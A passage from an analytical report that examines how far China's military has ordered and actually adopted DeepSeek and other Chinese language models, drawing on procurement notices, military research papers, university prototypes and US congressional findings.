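| Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology | Computing power for large models |

The list has no prices, dates or buyers. It also leaves out any state-owned winners, so readers can't use it to check the claim about a private majority. Almost everything on it is hardware. An "all-in-one system" usually means a server with models already installed. Only Zhejiang Hengda's project explicitly includes installing models. None of the five project titles mentions DeepSeek, which presumably appears in the specifications.

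CSET's award data make a private majority among DeepSeek contractors plausible. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, 243 reported no state ownership. Those 243 won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But state-owned companies won more money, about $243 million compared with $101 million, because their contracts averaged about $747,000 and the private firms' about $170,000. A server with a free model on it is a modest purchase that a small IT company can handle, so private firms' success with DeepSeek contracts may reveal little about who builds the PLA's more important systems.

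100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province with 266 employees, is cleared to work on classified projects. Cheung and Lau credit it with one of the biggest PLA contracts in this field and estimate that its defence contracts, all for AI hardware, are worth tens of millions of yuan. The buyers include the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation as well as the PLA, so the total doesn't measure military spending on DeepSeek.

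On 8 February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified documents in a bid. It banned the company, its legal representative and its bidding agent from all military procurement for a year. In the article that QOSHE reposted, Sun takes the case as evidence that suppliers exaggerate their abilities and that contract counts are a poor measure of military capability.

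The advice about contract counts is sound, but the penalty is weak evidence about suppliers' technical abilities. Sun does not say which documents were falsified, and they could have concerned finances or past contracts. Sun also describes such violations as common in PLA procurement and does not link the bid to DeepSeek. The case shows that an award can rest on false information and that the PLA catches at least some offenders. It does not show whether 100 Trust had already delivered the equipment from its earlier contracts.

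### What a request for DeepSeek proves

In April 2026, two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, described several individual requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One request shows that a mention of DeepSeek can mean little. They report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with "DeepSeek-70B" and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

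The request is for sixteen H100s, American chips that the United States has banned from export to China since 2022. It names both DeepSeek and Qwen, so a search for either would find it. The two models' weights need about 204 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, while the sixteen chips have 1,280 GB in total, at 80 GB each. The laboratory may have planned to train the models further, run many copies or do other work on the same machine. The request is good evidence that its researchers intended to use DeepSeek, since they specified a version and a purpose, but they could switch to another model without buying anything new.

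Most of the contracts on Jamestown's list mention DeepSeek mainly to specify performance, since the server must be powerful enough to run the model. The military has awarded contracts for these servers, but DeepSeek itself may only have been named in a document. In early 2025, a buyer might also have written "DeepSeek" as shorthand for any good Chinese language model.

Requests for software are better evidence of what the buyer intends, because they specify tasks. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". These are military tasks, unlike most of what the hospitals and police units announced. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested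 a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". A supplier could meet that requirement with software that lets the user switch between models, so the unit might hardly use DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial Chinese models, but caution that public procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The requests they quote show that several military buyers wanted DeepSeek for specific tasks, some of them close to combat, but do not establish that the PLA is deploying it.

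Searches for "DeepSeek" also miss some purchases. A buyer who asks only for a "large model" may receive DeepSeek's, and a product sold under another brand may be built on a DeepSeek model. TRS switched its Tuotian model to a DeepSeek base in 2024, so a military customer could have ordered Tuotian without "DeepSeek" appearing in the contract.

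## How far orders have turned into military use

The first military orders for DeepSeek models came within weeks of release. No public record gives a date on which any PLA unit began to use the models regularly, so the time from order to regular use is not publicly known.

### From release to order, and from order to use

The earliest procurement document that Haver found dates from February 2025, between 12 and 39 days after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. If the buyer meant V3, released in late December, the gap was at most about nine weeks. Either way, the buyer had little time to test the model before naming it. A unit can easily add "DeepSeek" to the specification of a server it already meant to buy, so fast orders don't prove that the PLA had studied the model and decided to rely on it.

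A contract can follow a tender quickly. Haver describes a November 2024 tender, probably from a PLA body, for a system that would use generative AI to spot early signs of infectious disease in online data. The bidding results came out the next month. Most of the AI requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had deadlines of three to six months. On these timetables, a unit that requested a DeepSeek system in May 2025 would have chosen a supplier in June and received the system by December.

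By November 2026, suppliers had had enough time to deliver most of what the PLA ordered in early 2025. The public record does not show whether staff now use those systems every day, suppliers failed to deliver them, or users gave up after a month. Follow-up orders would help to tell these cases apart, because a unit that depends on a system has to pay for maintenance, training and new hardware. However, none of the published counts links a first order to later purchases by the same unit.

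The PLA was quick to order DeepSeek's models and probably quick to install some of them, as its hospitals did. It is unknown how quickly it has made them part of military work. In a letter about Nvidia, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, described DeepSeek as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". That is true of hospital computers, but most readers would take it to mean command or weapons systems, and the published notices do not show that DeepSeek is integrated into those.

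The Pentagon has offered commercial chatbots to staff across the department since December 2025, whereas the published PLA notices come from individual units, hospitals and laboratories. Buying AI does not guarantee quick use in the United States either. One summary in CSET's *Reports* list describes the US government's security approval process as a major barrier to getting secure systems to troops quickly. Another, from September 2026, describes AI decision-support systems as already transforming how the US military operates. There is no public count of PLA users to compare with American figures, and even a large number of accounts would not show that commanders relied on the answers.

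### Military language models before DeepSeek

The PLA and its suppliers had been working with language models for more than a year before R1. In November 2023 DataExa, a company in Xiamen, advertised what it called China's first military large model, Tianji. Haver traces it to a platform that combined ChatGLM with two foreign models, Meta's Llama and the BigScience research project's BLOOM. DataExa, which was selling the model, claimed that it served over 70 military purposes, including combat command.

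Researchers also adapted foreign models themselves. In June 2024, a team from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described building a model for open-source intelligence from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The team judged that existing language models made things up too often to be used directly for this work. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that two researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had used Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies".

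This research also used Chinese models. In October 2024, a research academy of Norinco, the maker of the P60, filed a patent application for an intelligence model based on ChatGLM. Its designers proposed training the model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite data and public material. That same month, according to IANS, a military buyer asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. Buyers soon requested the same arrangement with DeepSeek.

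Probasco and colleagues collected requests from 2023 and 2024 that show what the PLA hoped to do with AI in general. Many were for decision-support systems, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Some buyers wanted to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others wanted to find American ships and submarines, produce deepfakes, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers did not count the requests by technique, so the number that called for a language model is unknown, but controlling 80 aircraft mostly requires other kinds of software.

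Military buyers already had projects, suppliers and a list of tasks when DeepSeek arrived, which helps explain why the first orders came so quickly. A unit that had planned around GLM or Llama could switch to DeepSeek, a stronger Chinese model with a permissive licence, without starting a new programme.

### Prototypes from two universities

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University published a summary of a planning system built with DeepSeek. According to Reuters, they said the system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, deployments and other variables, in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

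The figures measure only speed, not whether the assessments were correct or whether a commander who used them would have made a better plan. The comparison with human planners is also odd, because a team would have to finish one scenario every 17 seconds to get through 10,000 in 48 hours, far too fast to think seriously about a battle. The 48 hours may be an estimate, or the time planners needed with older simulation software.

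The system's rate works out at 4.8 milliseconds per scenario. If DeepSeek wrote only 100 tokens about each one, it would have to produce about 21,000 tokens a second, or more than 400,000 with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per scenario. A large cluster of chips might manage that. But it seems more likely that ordinary simulation software calculated the outcomes while DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results, in which case much of the gain would have little to do with DeepSeek.

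Even if the figure is right, faster assessment shortens only one part of planning. Suppose assessment takes 48 hours, and gathering reports, agreeing on a plan and sending out orders take another 24. Cutting assessment to 48 seconds would reduce the total from 72 hours to just over 24, making planning about three times as fast.

Beihang University in Beijing, known for its military aviation research, filed a patent application in 2025 for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to act against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning drones and light aircraft. A patent applicant has to explain an invention well enough for an expert to reproduce it, but does not have to build a full system, test it in the field or find a buyer. Beihang's engineers, like the P60's, would have to choose between running a small model on board and relying on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

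Reuters saw two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. The article links only Beihang's to DeepSeek. Neither Beihang nor the Xi'an university is part of the PLA, so the Xi'an system is at most a prototype by an outside institution, and Beihang's invention counts as "named in a document".

### What PLA researchers claim and doubt

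Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have praised DeepSeek in papers that Cheung and Lau summarise. Li Wei and colleagues told a 2025 conference on command and control that DeepSeek's design cut the energy used in training by roughly 40 percent compared with models in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4, with no loss of accuracy. In a journal article on drone combat, Ma Yuexuan and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and argued that it could therefore run on drones.

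OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the energy used to train it, so both comparisons depend on estimates. The energy saved in training also matters little to a drone, which would only run the finished model after DeepSeek had trained it in a data centre. Even if DeepSeek's model is smaller than GPT-4, its 671 billion parameters are too many to fit on a small drone.

Another team at the university, from its College of Electronic Countermeasures, expects DeepSeek to combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a live picture of the signals on a battlefield, so that commanders could respond to jamming sooner. But R1 and V3 read only text, so other software would first have to interpret the radar signals and put the results into words. The paper's title refers to the "future development" of this kind of awareness, so the paper is better read as a forecast than as a report of something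 the PLA can already do.

PLA authors object to R1's size and say that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations describe varying response times, results that are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests on very few cases. Small tests are a serious problem where mistakes can kill people. If a system made no dangerous error in 20 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 trials without an error.

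Some PLA authors also worry that open models could expose code, leak data or make manipulation easier. An enemy who downloads the same weights can practise misleading the model before a war. Supporters of DeepSeek propose distributed verification, watermarks that help trace material, and stronger login checks. These measures might limit leaks and unauthorised access, but they would not prevent V3 from selecting the wrong target.

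The people who are enthusiastic about DeepSeek are often also sceptical of it. Cheung and Lau cite Li and colleagues for both the energy claim and the security measures, and the drone article for both DeepSeek's small size and the weaknesses in testing. This caution is older than DeepSeek. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences recommended in November 2023 that generative AI be introduced gradually into intelligence work on defence technology and that its performance be evaluated. Three months later, researchers from the same academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. The small, short projects in the PLA's procurement requests fit this advice.

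A shortage of chips could also slow the move from experiment to use, and Cheung and Lau list it among the unsolved problems. WireScreen (2026), an American business-data company, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named specific AI chips. The PLA clearly wanted the hardware, but these requests do not show that the buyers have enough chips to serve many users.

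### Notices from 2026

The *Joint Investigation Report*, issued on 20 November 2026 by the US House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security, is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. In the foreword, published by the Homeland Security committee, the two chairmen say they requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, received classified briefings and met industry representatives. The Chinese military's purchases were a side issue, and IANS has summarised the committees' findings on them.

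IANS reports that in January 2026 a military buyer asked for servers for development work with Qwen and DeepSeek, as part of an "intelligent command information system". Of these notices, this one comes closest to describing use in a command post. But the word "development" suggests that engineers were still building the system, so the case counts as "ordered".

A request for comments issued in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and the models of MiniMax, another Chinese company. All four had to work entirely on an internal military network. The buyer wanted to use them to write software and build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. A request for comments normally comes before a firm order, so this case counts only as "named in a document".

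IANS gives no year for the May request or for two July notices. News agencies usually omit the current year, which points to 2026. The models named in the May request support that date, because Moonshot did not release its first large open-weight Kimi model until July 2025.

On 2 July, a military buyer asked for a locally run DeepSeek or Qwen model to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. Civilian hospitals gave DeepSeek the same tasks in early 2025. A 10 July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range.

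The year of the cyber range notice is less certain. IANS quotes two phrases from it that McFaul and Bresnick also quote from the March 2025 request for a cyber range in Anhui. The July notice, perhaps from 2025, could be a later step in the same purchase, or another unit may have copied the wording. Counting the two notices as separate purchases would therefore be risky.

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. They had good reason to publicise one, since they were arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese models. But their report also has a classified annex, so the lack of a public example is only modest evidence that none exists. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese-made tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That shows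 what the model can contribute to a real attack, but it is not evidence of PLA use.

### Whether DeepSeek is becoming interchangeable

The notices with known or probable dates suggest that DeepSeek is becoming one option among several.

| Date | What the buyer wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | Cyber range in Anhui | DeepSeek "and other large models" |
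| May 2025 | Chips for a research laboratory | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, documents and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May, probably 2026 | Software and agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | Medical records and clinical advice | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July, 2025 or 2026 | Cyber range | DeepSeek |

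DeepSeek appeared far more often than Qwen in the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw. The three notices that certainly or probably date from 2026 all name both models. The sample is small, and the committees chose some of the documents while investigating Chinese models that American companies also use. They had a particular reason to look for Qwen because Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models for customer support. McFaul and Bresnick add that the PLA has requested models from iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition.

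Switching models is fairly easy when a system searches a unit's documents and passes the relevant text to the model. An engineer can install a different model and leave the documents and search program as they are. A fine-tuned system is harder to change because a LoRA adapter trained for one model does not fit another with different weights. The contractor has to repeat the training, although it can reuse the examples. Staff would also have to test the new model, which could take longer than installing it.

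Buyers also have reasons to consider models other than DeepSeek's. The House chairmen report that NIST, the US standards agency, identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far. They also allege closer contact between Zhipu and the PLA. According to IANS, people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

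If buyers now treat DeepSeek as replaceable, fewer procurement notices naming it would not mean the PLA was losing interest in language models.

Chinese military researchers also use American models to help train their own. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, over 60 of which Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed. The full article, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, describes a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely on military networks. Any code sent to OpenAI would have left China's networks, so the researchers would have had to keep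 classified code out of this step.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Other papers in the review describe shrinking image models for drones and running target recognition on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. The article names no American model in those two cases, so not all 80 documents are examples of copying from American companies.

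These projects make a Chinese label a less reliable sign of Chinese technology. The same is true of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which is partly based on Meta's technology. The projects also show why the PLA may not need the best commercial model for every task. A small model that sorts posts or summarises code is cheaper to run and easier to keep on a closed network. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that such training transfers selected abilities into a cheaper system under local control, but does not make its owner independent of the most advanced models.
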